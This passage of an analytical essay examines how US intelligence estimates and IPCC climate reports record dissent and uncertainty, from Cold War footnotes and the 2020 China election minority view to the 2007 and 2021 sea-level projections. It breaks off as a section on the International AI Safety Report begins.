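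The rules did not cover a Director who disagreed with all the chiefs, since the estimate was his own paper and he could hardly dissent from it. Dulles faced this problem in February 1956, over an estimate of the consequences of sending US arms to Israel. The Board, the representatives and the chiefs expected any shipment to meet strong and united Arab opposition. Dulles expected the same of a large shipment, but he thought a moderate, largely defensive one had an even chance of avoiding the worst consequences. No chief would accept a position in between. Dulles could have printed his own view as the estimate and put the others' views in footnotes. Instead, he invited the chiefs to state their view in paragraph 5, as that of a majority of the committee, and put his own in paragraph 6, as that of the Director. The United States did not send the arms at that time, so neither forecast was tested.

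On 19 September 1962, US intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic offensive weapons in Cuba. John McCone, who had succeeded Allen Dulles as Director of Central Intelligence, correctly believed the opposite. But he was in France when the agency chiefs approved the estimate, and it went out under his authority without recording his view.

### Dissents that served the dissenter

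Kent defended the use of dissenting footnotes but distrusted many of them. When the Air Force wanted money to develop a nuclear-powered aircraft, it would dissent from any suggestion that the Soviets had little interest in building one. In the late 1950s the Board expected a modest increase in the Soviet Union's jet heavy bombers, while the Air Force, which wanted a large fleet of B-52s, expected a very considerable one. The Navy objected to any hint that North Vietnam was supplying its forces in the south by coastal junk, because stopping that traffic was the Navy's job. The Navy's records showed nothing getting through, but large quantities of material kept turning up near the coast.

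Some dissents defended a doctrine. The Army was willing to estimate that the Soviets would fight a major war in Europe without nuclear weapons, which would have justified keeping a large army. INR's representatives sometimes objected on behalf of the State Department's policy officials, who had more power in the department than its intelligence staff. Kent did not think all of this was cynical, because officers who had always equated the strength of their service with the safety of the country could sincerely believe what they wrote. Other dissents had no apparent motive. In one case the Board and a single chief gave opposite answers about which side a developing country would take in a war between the superpowers, and neither had much evidence.

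A reader who knows that the Air Force made the higher forecast of Soviet bombers can allow for its interest in bombers. But a forecast that serves an agency's interest may still be right. Kent accepted that the estimates of the mid-1960s tended to understate Soviet strategic forces, so an officer who always guessed high would sometimes have been closer than the Board. Nobody kept a reliable tally of whose forecasts were closer. In the 1950s Kent's office spent almost three years checking about a hundred old estimates against later events. It could check forecasts of economic growth or the date of a new weapon, but on less tangible matters the only account of what had happened since was often another estimate.

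Robert Carlin, who headed INR's Northeast Asia division from 1989 to 2002, wrote about footnotes from the dissenter's side in *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote* (2005), where he compared them to "unpleasant noises at a banquet". He thought a dissent should say what is true instead, and why. But space was short, so dissenters often wrote only that the text was wrong or that the evidence did not support it. A policymaker who reads such a note knows that somebody objects, but not what to believe or prepare for instead. These short notes contrast with the almost unlimited length that Kent described, and with Hilsman's thousand words.

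By Carlin's account, managers stopped many dissents that analysts were ready to make, because they were nervous about opposing the whole intelligence community. An agency could avoid the embarrassment by staying silent and hoping that INR would object. INR probably took proportionally more footnotes than any other agency, and other agencies seldom joined them. A footnote signed by INR alone could therefore express the doubts of several agencies, but readers could not tell when it did.

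Carlin also wrote that drafters sometimes outmanoeuvred a dissenter by changing the disputed passage after the argument. The footnote then seemed to answer nothing, and its author had to drop it at the final meeting even though the dispute was unresolved. Carlin wrote with comic exaggeration, named no estimate in which this had happened, and came from the agency with the most to complain about. Still, the tactic is easy to imagine in any system where one party controls the text and another controls only the note. It would be much less effective if dissenters could rewrite their notes after the last change to the text.

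### Rules after the Iraq estimate

An October 2002 estimate wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although INR recorded its dissent on the nuclear programme. Several reforms followed. A 2004 law created a Director of National Intelligence, who took charge of the joint estimates and of the National Intelligence Council, which had inherited the work of Kent's office. The head of the CIA, the agency that contributed most to the estimates, no longer controlled them. In 2005 a presidential commission recommended that analysts flag their disagreements clearly for policymakers. Carlin said this idea came up every so often and rarely worked.

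Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007, now sets the rule on dissent. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), applies to all the agencies' analysis. Its requirement on disagreement is a single sentence at the end of a standard about explaining changes from earlier judgments. Under it, significant differences, such as those between two agencies' analysts, should be "fully considered and brought to the attention of customers", meaning the officials who use the analysis.

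This sentence is broader than the 1947 directive, since it covers every analytic product and any significant difference, whether or not an agency chief has formally dissented. It is also looser, because it does not require an author to identify the dissenter, give the dissenter's reasons, or put this information where a busy reader will see it. An author could arguably satisfy it by writing that some analysts disagree.

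Other parts of the directive cover what a good dissent would contain. Analysts should state the assumptions on which an argument depends, explain what follows if those assumptions are wrong, name developments that would change the judgment, and assess alternative hypotheses. They must also now use the shared vocabulary that Kent gave up on, choosing expressions of probability from a fixed scale on which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent. Analysts who suspect bias or political pressure can complain in confidence to an ombuds, an official who works independently of the managers.

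### The minority view on China

A dispute about China and the 2020 election shows these rules in practice. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) went to the president and Congress in classified form on 7 January 2021, and the government published a shorter version with identical judgments that March. The Council drafted it with the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and INR. The National Intelligence Officer for Cyber, the senior official who leads the Council's work on that subject, oversaw the report's preparation but dissented from one of its five key judgments.

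The dissent appears twice in the report. One sentence in the key judgments records that the officer thinks China did take some steps against Trump's re-election, and a later box headed "Minority View" gives the officer's reasons.

| Point | Main text | Minority view |
|---|---|---|
| What China did | Considered influence efforts intended to change the outcome, but did not deploy them | Took at least some steps to undermine Trump's chances, mainly through social media, official statements and state media |
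| What China wanted | Stable relations; neither result was worth the risk of getting caught | Trump's defeat, and a more predictable member of the establishment in his place |
| How it handled the risk of a backlash | Relied on its usual economic measures and lobbying | Adjusted its influence efforts to avoid one |
| Interference with voting systems | None | No information suggesting any |
| Confidence | High | Moderate |

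This dissent is much better drafted than the notes Carlin complained about. The officer stated the points of agreement, including that Beijing was mainly trying to counter anti-China policies, and gave specific reasons for dissenting. The officer gave more weight to signs that China had begun some influence efforts and increased them, especially in the summer of 2020, than to information that it had decided to stay out.

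Part of the dispute was about what counted as election influence. The National Intelligence Council defined it as efforts by a foreign government to affect an election directly or indirectly, including voters' preferences. The officer argued that some of China's activity met this definition, but the denial in the main text covered only efforts intended to change the outcome. A government might attack a candidate online to make his policies unpopular, and so affect voters' preferences, without trying to decide who won. Read literally, the two judgments conflict less directly than they seem to, and readers can't tell how much of the disagreement would have remained if both sides had answered the same question.

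The Council's confidence levels describe the quality of the evidence and reasoning, though they are easy to misread as probabilities. The officer's "moderate" confidence means that the information was credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for a higher rating. Neither side gave a probability, so the reader is in roughly the same position as the State Department's planner in 1951. The Council's definitions also list differences among analysts as a possible feature of moderate and low confidence, but not of high confidence. A judgment can deserve high confidence even if one colleague reads the evidence differently, but the main text did not explain why a dissent by the official in charge had left its confidence unchanged.

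The public version lacks two other parts of a usable record. Neither side named a finding that would change its mind. No one said what the government should do differently if the officer was right, although the assessment was part of a process that could lead to sanctions.

The attribution drew the strongest complaint. In a memorandum of 7 January, quoted by The Washington Times (2021), John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, objected that the assessment gave "the false impression" that only the cyber officer held the minority view. Barry Zulauf, the agencies' ombudsman, had found in interviews that others held it too. Ratcliffe also alleged that CIA managers had pressed analysts to withdraw their support for the minority view. He was a Trump appointee who shared that view, so his account of the CIA's motives calls for some caution.

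His point about the number of dissenters has since gained support. The Trump administration declassified a set of records in July 2026, and IANS's *US spy agencies split over China election intel* (2026) describes an October 2020 email in which the Council's Director for Election Threat Analysis told the agencies that he and the cyber officer both believed Beijing had taken "low-level, exploratory steps" to denigrate the president and shape voters' perceptions. Wesley Wark's *The Trump dump* quotes the director's reason for writing a separate paper: "Rather than continue to argue about this and drive you all nuts". So at least two officials held the view three months before the assessment, which named one dissenter.

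The number of dissenters doesn't show who was right, for the reasons Keith gave against counting experts. But it affects how seriously readers take a dissent, because one person's view is easy to dismiss as a quirk. The other analysts were omitted because footnotes traditionally state an agency's position, which leaves out analysts who disagree with their own agency's concurrence. Adding words such as "and some analysts at two other agencies" would have answered Ratcliffe's objection, though the agencies concerned might not have welcomed it.

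Zulauf reported that analysts of China hesitated to describe Chinese actions as undue influence or interference, and that some were reluctant to see their work support policies they disagreed with. Ratcliffe thought the specialists on China and on Russia were using different terms for the same kinds of action. If Ratcliffe was right, much of the dispute concerned the standard for comparing countries, and it should have been recorded beside the definitions at the front rather than in a box about China.

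The case also shows how unclear it had become whose judgment the estimates represented. The main text gave the judgment of the intelligence community, but the Director, its nominal head, disagreed with it, as Dulles had in 1956. Dulles's view appeared in the next paragraph, whereas the public assessment had only a line referring readers to Ratcliffe's memorandum.

The dispute returned on 16 July 2026, when Trump cited the newly released records in an address and argued that parts of the government had suppressed intelligence about China. The White House (2026) said that it had coordinated with ODNI, the CIA (by then run by Ratcliffe) and others in preparing the speech. PBS's *Fact-checking Trump's address on China, the 2020 election and what documents show* noted that the published assessment already reflected the disagreement. Just Security argued that a cover-up was hard to reconcile with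 a July 2020 CIA assessment of Chinese cyber activity, which had gone to cleared readers across the national-security agencies. Lawfare argued that Trump had moved from the fact that some analysts disagreed to the claim that the intelligence community had hidden the truth, and from there to the claim that the election was stolen.

Publishing the minority view made the charge of concealment easy to check but did not prevent it. If the assessment had also mentioned the second official, an accuser would have had less to reveal. Trump ordered ODNI, the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to investigate how the government had handled the intelligence. As a result, people who had worked on an openly disputed judgment faced an inquiry more than five years later.

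The agencies used a different format for the origin of COVID-19, listing their positions separately. A June 2023 ODNI report stated that the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured natural infection from an animal, that the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident, and that the CIA and one other agency could not decide. In January 2025 the CIA began to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence. Such a list avoids presenting any agency as an outlier and lets readers see which one has changed its position. It also tempts readers to count the agencies as if their judgments were independent. ODNI usefully warned that the FBI and the Department of Energy had reached their conclusion for different reasons.

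### Joint estimates in late 2026

Both formats depend on the agencies working on a common document, which they have done less since 2025. According to *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026), a Reuters report of 3 November, the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, amid a feud with ODNI, then under Tulsi Gabbard. The CIA still shared intelligence with the Council and worked with it on some reports, but its analysts concentrated on the agency's own assessments. The Council had relied heavily on the CIA for subjects such as Iran and Russia, and it had also lost staff to budget cuts. Two people familiar with the matter said the Council's output had slowed.

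The agencies dispute some of this. A CIA spokesperson said that the agency participates fully in the Council's process, and an ODNI official said that the number of assessments was close to "historic trendlines". There are also signs of recovery. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and one US official said that her successor, Jay Clayton, values the Council. A second version of Banco and Landay's report adds that, according to an intelligence official, the CIA has recently begun co-authoring some assessments again. But five current and former officials said that the Council had produced nothing focused on the war in Iran, at a time when the administration was considering whether to resume strikes.

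When agencies write separately, their disagreements don't appear as dissents. An official has to obtain several papers, notice that they conflict, and work out whether each agency knew of the others' evidence. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, told Banco and Landay that this creates "little lily pads" and everybody can pick one to listen to. Eisenhower had refused to let the Air Force general brief him separately.

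Fear of reprisals threatens dissent. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the National Intelligence Council's acting chair and his deputy. Weeks earlier the Council had judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, which contradicted the president's case for rapid deportations. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Two former officials and one current official have since told Reuters that some analysts avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views. They did not say which topics the analysts avoid, and outsiders cannot measure how common this is.

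Even moderate caution of this kind would make a missing footnote weaker evidence of agreement. Suppose an agency privately disagrees with 30 percent of the judgments it reviews. If it records 90 percent of those disagreements, there is about a 4 percent chance that it disagrees with a judgment that has no footnote. If fear reduces the share recorded to 20 percent, that chance rises to about 26 percent, and a reader cannot tell this from a page without footnotes.

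The losses would also be skewed toward views the president dislikes. In Kent's time, dissents favoured a range of conclusions because the Air Force, the Navy and the State Department wanted different things and each could protect its own officers. White House pressure favours the same conclusions in every agency at once. It discourages both main text and footnotes that the president would dislike, and makes a dissent that supports him safer to write than the judgment it disputes.

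## How the IPCC reports disagreement

Volunteer scientists from many countries write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and governments with opposed interests then have to agree on every line of the summary for policymakers. No single official is responsible for the reports, whereas one official is responsible for a US intelligence estimate, and the agencies that may dissent from it all serve the same president.

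The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member countries. Its authors assess published studies in cycles that usually last five to seven years, and it does no research of its own. Separate working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to reduce emissions. Each group produces a long report in chapters, with a short Summary for Policymakers. A synthesis report then combines the main findings.

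Scientists may disagree about a finding, while governments may disagree about whether the summary should include it or how to word it. The IPCC has different rules for these disputes and tends to record them in different places.

### What authors must do with rival views

A chapter's lead authors are responsible for its content. The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013) requires them to identify "disparate views" that have significant scientific or technical support, and to give the arguments for them. They must also record in the report any scientifically valid view that they can't reconcile with the consensus. These duties are stricter than those of US intelligence analysts, whose rules cover disagreement in a single sentence.

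Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who do not write it. They check that the authors have considered reviewers' comments properly and that the text reflects genuine controversies. If significant differences of scientific opinion remain, they must ensure that an annex to the report describes them. After the governments accept a report, the IPCC publishes the earlier drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies. Readers can therefore see which objections the authors rejected and why, but finding a particular objection can take a long search. The 2021 report on the physical science alone drew more than 78,000 comments.

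The procedures do not provide for naming authors who disagree with the rest of their team. A chapter attributes a rival view to the studies that support it, so a lead author who loses an argument with colleagues cannot add a dissenting footnote as an agency chief can. The authors also decide which views have enough support to mention. A team whose members all favour the same kind of model could leave out a rival in good faith, and only the review editors and reviewers could stop them.

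The IPCC records disputes about errors more explicitly. If the original authors and successive review groups cannot agree on how to correct a published statement, the IPCC's chair signs a "Contested Erratum", which reports the claimed error and states that the matter must wait for a later assessment. The procedure does not cover mere differences of opinion with the authors.

### Evidence and agreement

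Authors describe how sure they are of a finding in a standard vocabulary. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, told authors to start with two ratings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. The combination determines what they should report:

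| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise both ratings | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise both ratings | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No explicit instruction | No explicit instruction | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise both ratings |
| Low agreement | Both ratings | No explicit instruction | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise both ratings |

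Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. It rises with better evidence and greater agreement, but there is no formula for it, so two teams could give different confidence levels to findings with the same evidence and agreement ratings. The IPCC reports probabilities on a separate scale, where "likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "unlikely" at most 33 percent. US intelligence analysts define "likely" differently.

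The IPCC's 2022 report on reducing emissions found that progress in aligning financial flows with the goals of the Paris Agreement "remains slow", and that the climate finance that analysts can track is unevenly distributed across regions and sectors. *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025), a talk by the IPCC's chair, used this finding as an example of confidence language. To rate it, authors would ask how complete the investment records are and whether independent datasets are consistent. They would then ask whether the people who study those records draw the same conclusion. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, the guidance allows either a confidence level or a probability. A confidence level is the natural choice here because it makes little sense to calculate the probability that progress is "slow", and the published finding has "high confidence". The chapter should also include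 what the guidance calls a traceable account, which explains how the authors judged the evidence and the agreement.

Readers of the summary see only the result of the last step, the rating "high confidence". It could mean robust evidence and high agreement, but the guidance would also allow it for medium evidence on which everyone agrees. The finding also puts two claims under one rating. Analysts can check the uneven distribution against spending records, but what counts as "slow" depends on how fast they think finance should move. A reader who accepts the first claim but disputes the second can't tell from the rating whether the authors had the same doubt.

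It also isn't always clear whose agreement is being rated. The IPCC's procedures refer to agreement in the literature, while *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a scholarly book on the IPCC, describes the rating as one of expert agreement. The two can differ, since forty papers that use the same model may agree closely even if many specialists distrust the model. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three special reports published after the fifth assessment, notes criticism that the vocabulary was applied inconsistently in that assessment and that the distinctions between its scales remained unclear. Precise terms can also make a sentence hard to follow. Skea's example of "over-enthusiastic" use was a statement in the 2014 synthesis report that emissions under countries' pledges were not consistent with paths "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C.

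Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. They wanted teams to decide early which topics needed a range of views and which needed a collective judgment, before a dispute made that choice harder. But they did not ask teams to publish the individual estimates, so readers cannot see how much the authors disagreed at the start.

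### When low agreement becomes low confidence

Suppose a coastal city asks how much the sea will rise and how fast the land under the city is sinking. Specialists have good measurements for the first question but are split. Half expect ice sheets to collapse and raise the sea by 1.5 metres, and half expect no collapse and a rise of 60 centimetres. Hardly anyone has taken measurements for the second question, but the few people who have looked at it agree. Authors could reasonably assign low confidence to an answer to either question.

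The city needs to respond differently to each. It should pay for a survey of the land. More measurements of the same kind may not help with the ice, so the city needs research that could show which camp has the right model. In the meantime, it might build a sea wall with foundations strong enough to support a higher wall later. A planner who sees only "low confidence" can't choose between these responses, because the label merges disagreement with lack of evidence, much as pooling merges rival estimates into one number.

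A "low confidence" label can also make a disputed outcome look improbable. If specialists are evenly split over whether the sea will rise by more than a metre, authors should have low confidence that it will and equally low confidence that it won't. If the summary includes only the first statement, many readers will think such a rise is unlikely. The guidance for authors states that confidence is not a probability, but local officials who read the summary probably won't have read the guidance.

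Reporting the ratings for both evidence and agreement, as the guidance requires when evidence is limited and agreement is low, would at least show that there is a dispute. To act on it, a reader also needs to know the rival positions and the reasons for them. The guidance leaves these to the chapter, and under it authors are to present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern. This keeps reports to a manageable length, but a reader can't tell whether the authors left a topic out because it was minor or because they couldn't agree.

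### The ice missing from the 2007 range

Sea level rises because water expands as it warms and because glaciers and ice sheets lose ice to the ocean. The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica can lose ice by melting or by flowing faster into the sea. In early 2002, much of Larsen B, a floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within weeks. The glaciers behind it then sped up, apparently because the shelf had been holding them back. The ice-sheet models of the time did not reproduce the collapse or the glaciers' speedup.

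In its 2007 summary, the working group on physical science projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, across six emissions scenarios. The projections included ice flow at the rates observed from 1993 to 2003 but excluded any acceleration, because the group found too little published work to base a number on. The group disclosed this exclusion in a column heading and in the text. It wrote that the upper ends of the ranges would rise by another 10 to 20 centimetres if ice flow increased in proportion to warming. It could not rule out larger values, and it declined to give a best estimate or an upper bound for the total rise.

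The IPCC's 2001 report had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres. The newer range was narrower and had a lower upper limit, even though events such as the collapse of Larsen B had given scientists reason to be less certain. It was narrower partly because it measured the spread among models that all left out the same process.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, made this their main example of how the search for consensus can hide a risk. They argued that this search had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that numerical estimates of those outcomes then became anchored in policymakers' minds. According to the extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, the West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. The 2001 summary had given a figure for its possible contribution after 2100, but the 2007 summary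 didn't mention it. Oppenheimer and colleagues presumed that the IPCC authors had failed to agree because recent observations had shown the models to be inadequate. They thought the IPCC could have explored the risk in other ways, such as analysing past observations or formally asking experts for their estimates.

They also described a precedent from ozone research. From 1974, scientists projected damage to the ozone layer with models based on reactions between gases. Nearly all the models omitted reactions on the surfaces of particles, which most researchers had discounted. In 1985 scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which turned out to depend on those reactions. Some scientists had been concerned about them, but assessments had generally played down their omission.

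Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group, and several colleagues rejected the criticism in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), calling some of the article's statements misleading. According to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, they argued that the report had openly said there was no consensus on how much rapid ice loss could add to sea level rise. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) replied in *Response* that a qualification in the text does not serve the same purpose as a number in a prominent table.

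Oppenheimer had the better argument about how people use such a summary, although Solomon was right that this one concealed nothing. An engineer who copied 59 centimetres into a design would have lost the caveat, and one who read the caveat would still have found no figure for the larger rise that the IPCC could not exclude. The table's range left out the disputed part. Experts had failed to agree on any number for the risk from the ice sheets, which is different from agreeing that the risk was low.

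The climate scientist James Hansen suspected that specialists were also reluctant to state their fears publicly. Hansen (2007) recalled that a lawyer challenged him to name a glaciologist who agreed publicly that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions continued on their usual path. He could not immediately think of one, although relevant scientists had expressed deep concern to him in conversations and emails. His impression of these private exchanges is weak evidence of how common the concern was. But if it was common, the IPCC would not have recorded it, despite its duty to record rival views, because its authors work mainly from published studies.

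### A separate high outcome in 2021

By 2021 more work on rapid ice loss had been published, and *Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis* treated the subject differently. It left a disputed high outcome out of the likely range but gave a figure for it in the summary.

| | 2007 summary | 2021 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Main range | 18–59 cm by the 2090s, across six scenarios | By 2100, 28–55 cm with very low emissions and 63–101 cm with very high emissions |
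| Status of the range | Based on models | Likely, with medium confidence |
| Disputed ice loss | 10–20 cm more if ice flow grows with warming; larger values not excluded | With very high emissions, a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 cannot be ruled out; low confidence |
| Where readers see it | Column heading and text | Text, and a dashed line above the likely ranges on a graph |

The two reports measure the rise from slightly different starting periods, so the ranges are not exactly comparable.

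Much of the dispute concerns a process called marine ice cliff instability. If a floating ice shelf disappears, it can expose a cliff of ice so tall that it collapses under its own weight. The collapse exposes another tall cliff behind it, and the retreat could continue far inland. The IPCC's 2021 report found low agreement on exactly how this would work and limited evidence that it had ever happened. Its high projections came partly from a model that includes the process and partly from a 2019 survey of ice-sheet specialists. Oppenheimer and Roger Cooke helped run the survey, which pooled the specialists' answers using Cooke's method.

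This is much more useful to a planner than the 2007 version. Someone designing a barrier to last until 2150 can see that one disputed process accounts for most of the difference between a rise of about one metre by 2100 and a rise of nearly two, and can follow the research on that process. The planner also has a reason to consider rises above 101 centimetres whatever happens to the ice cliffs, because "likely" allows up to a 34 percent chance that the true value lies outside the range.

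But the 2021 summary doesn't record a dissent, because it names no author or group of authors as expecting the high outcome. The summary is closer to the Board of National Estimates' practice of exploring a less likely outcome. A reader can't tell how many authors thought the likely range was too low. The summary also gives no probability for the high outcome, so a planner who needs to compare its cost with that of a higher barrier must find a probability elsewhere or do without.

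### How governments approve the summary

Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without going through the text. They approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a meeting that usually lasts a week, with the scientists who drafted it present. The IPCC describes this as a dialogue between those who write the reports and those who will use them. The scientists judge whether a proposed change is consistent with the chapters, and De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval* that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without the scientists' consent.

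*The Politics of Approval* traces the rule on disagreement to 1991, a year after a meeting on the first assessment ended at four in the morning with delegates shouting at each other. Under Principle 10 of the current rules (IPCC, last amended 2013), governments must use their best endeavours to reach consensus. If they can't agree on a report, they must explain their differing views, which the IPCC must record on request. Differences over science go in the report itself, and differences over policy or procedure go in the official report of the meeting.

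The chair puts a sentence to the meeting and takes silence as agreement. If delegates object or suggest changes, the scientists offer new wording. If this fails, the delegates who disagree may step aside with the scientists for an informal "huddle". Harder disputes go to a contact group co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If the dispute continues, the governments can note it in the summary, record it in the report of the meeting, or agree to delete the passage.

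The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023) describes a dispute in March 2023 over the draft summary of the synthesis report. A sentence on how much greenhouse gases had contributed to warming named carbon dioxide and methane in brackets. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete the brackets, while the United States wanted to keep the text. New Zealand proposed "carbon dioxide followed by methane", which would have shown which gas mattered more, and the scientists accepted it. Saudi Arabia and China objected that the two gases contribute differently in the short and the long term. The chair sent the question to a huddle, which agreed to delete the brackets and put each gas's contribution in a new footnote.

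The footnote attributes about 0.8°C of warming to carbon dioxide and 0.5°C to methane. This makes it more informative than the words it replaced, but fewer people will see it. Footnotes in US intelligence estimates record objections to a finding, whereas this one contains the finding and omits the objection. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell that five governments wanted the gases out of the main text.

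Governments had less influence over the confidence levels. At the same meeting, Ecuador questioned the "high confidence" label on one sentence, and India asked to delete the sentence. The chair reminded delegates that the scientists decided on such labels. The sentence stayed, with a wording change that Saudi Arabia suggested. Governments can therefore affect which findings appear and how prominently, but they are not supposed to bargain over how sure the scientists are.

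Some footnotes record a government's dissent. Skea gave two examples from the 2007 summary on reducing emissions. One records that Austria could not agree with a statement that nuclear power could supply 18 percent of the world's electricity in 2030 at carbon prices of up to 50 dollars a tonne. It gives no reason, which is the weakness Carlin complained of in short intelligence footnotes. The other, which records Tuvalu's objection to a reference to "low costs", is better because it cites the page of the full report where the authors wrote that the costs of forest projects rise significantly when estimates include the value of other uses of the land. A reader can look up that page and judge whether the summary was misleading.

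Such notes are uncommon partly because governments, as De Pryck observed, are reluctant to be named in the summary and usually ask to put their reservations in the report of the meeting. In 2018 Saudi Arabia stated its "substantial disagreement" with references to countries' climate pledges in the special report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States stated that approving the summary did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Both statements are public, but readers have to know to look for them outside the summary.

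Deleting a passage leaves readers even less evidence of disagreement. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the fifth assessment, recalled that governments came close to removing a paragraph on climate justice from its synthesis report. The governments became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign. If the authors had given way, the summary would have shown no sign of the paragraph.

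### Caution and authority

Critics who say that consensus makes the IPCC too cautious are often describing two different problems. The 2007 sea-level range was incomplete because scientists would not print a number without enough published support, whereas the 2023 dispute over the gases came from governments. Removing governments from the process might have kept the gases in the main text, but adding the missing ice contribution to the sea-level range would have required scientists to report estimates on which they disagreed.

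Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested short reports on particular risks, written by small groups or even by competing teams of experts. Two teams could each give a clear account of the ice sheets without weakening it to satisfy the other. A policymaker would then have to decide how much to trust each team, as under Keith's proposal to keep rival models separate.

Defenders of line-by-line approval reply that it gives the summaries an authority that no team of scientists could. Chris Field and Vicente Barros, two former IPCC leaders whom De Pryck quotes, argued that the meetings create "broadly shared ownership" of the science. Once governments have approved a finding, others expect them not to dispute it in climate negotiations, and campaigners have begun to cite the summaries in court. *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024), which draws on observation of twelve author meetings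 and more than 200 interviews during the sixth assessment, reports that editing for consensus sometimes makes the text less clear, but that approval gives it a kind of authority that helps international action proceed.

Approval can also correct a bias among the scientists. *The Politics of Approval* reports that 60 percent of the authors who drafted the summaries for the last two assessments came from 14 countries. Delegates from developing countries use the approval meetings to contest how those authors framed the problem. De Pryck judged that some government comments are politically motivated but that most make the text clearer.

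The authority that government approval gives a summary has limits. Two months after approving the 2018 summary, the United States joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a proposal for the UN climate conference to "welcome" the report. Still, a strong sentence carries more weight when governments that would have preferred a weaker one have approved it. In 1995 the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence "suggests a discernible human influence" on climate, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal. Governments with an interest in doubting the 2021 finding could object to it during line-by-line approval, but they could not defeat it.

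Consensus therefore seems to serve the IPCC well where the evidence is strong, but it works badly for outcomes that are disputed, poorly modelled and potentially very damaging, because leaving them out is the easiest way for authors to agree. In 2021, governments approved a summary that included a sea level outcome in which the authors had low confidence, which suggests that the IPCC can reduce this problem without giving up consensus.

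### The 2010 review and the seventh assessment

The IPCC tightened its rules after critics found errors in the 2007 reports, including a poorly supported date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In its 2010 report, the Council recommended that lead authors explicitly document that they had considered a range of scientific viewpoints. It wanted senior authors and review editors to confirm that the team had duly considered properly documented alternative views. It also asked authors to give a traceable account of how they reached their ratings.

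The IPCC's response included the 2010 guidance on evidence and agreement, guidance on the role of review editors, and a procedure for correcting errors. These changes made it easier to check how authors had reached a judgment. The older duty to record valid views outside the consensus is still more demanding, because a team can document that it considered a rival view without telling the reader what the view was.

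The seventh assessment, which began in 2023, has so far brought little change. The IPCC's *Workshops on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems and on Methods of Assessment* (2026) still listed confidence language among the requirements for an assessment. In March 2026 governments received a list of 12 priorities for a review of the IPCC's rules (IPCC, 2026). The list included the selection of authors, conflicts of interest and the use of artificial intelligence, but not how reports should record differing views. The closest suggestion came from Şiir Kılkış, a member of the IPCC's elected scientific leadership, the Bureau, who proposed that review editors help find expert reviewers, especially for topics with low confidence or less agreement.

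Kılkış also asked for a plan in case governments fail to agree on a summary, and called the lack of one a void in the rules. Principle 10 sets out what governments should do with their differing views, but it is unclear on whether a summary counts as approved when some of them still object. Any attempt to settle this would be contentious. Saudi Arabia called consensus a red line when Bureau members discussed how the IPCC decides its timetables.

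Such a plan is already needed. By May 2025, Skea reported, governments had failed at three meetings to agree on a timetable for the seventh assessment's main reports. At a later meeting, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, most countries supported a proposed schedule, but positions remained entrenched. Under Principle 10, disagreements over procedure are recorded in the official report of the meeting, but governments have had trouble agreeing on those reports too. At their 62nd session, they did not approve the report of the 61st.

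## How the International AI Safety Report marks where experts diverge

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. Governments cannot veto any of its text, unlike IPCC summaries, which they must approve line by line. The countries at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, agreed to support the report. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, to chair it. An interim report came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

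### Who can object

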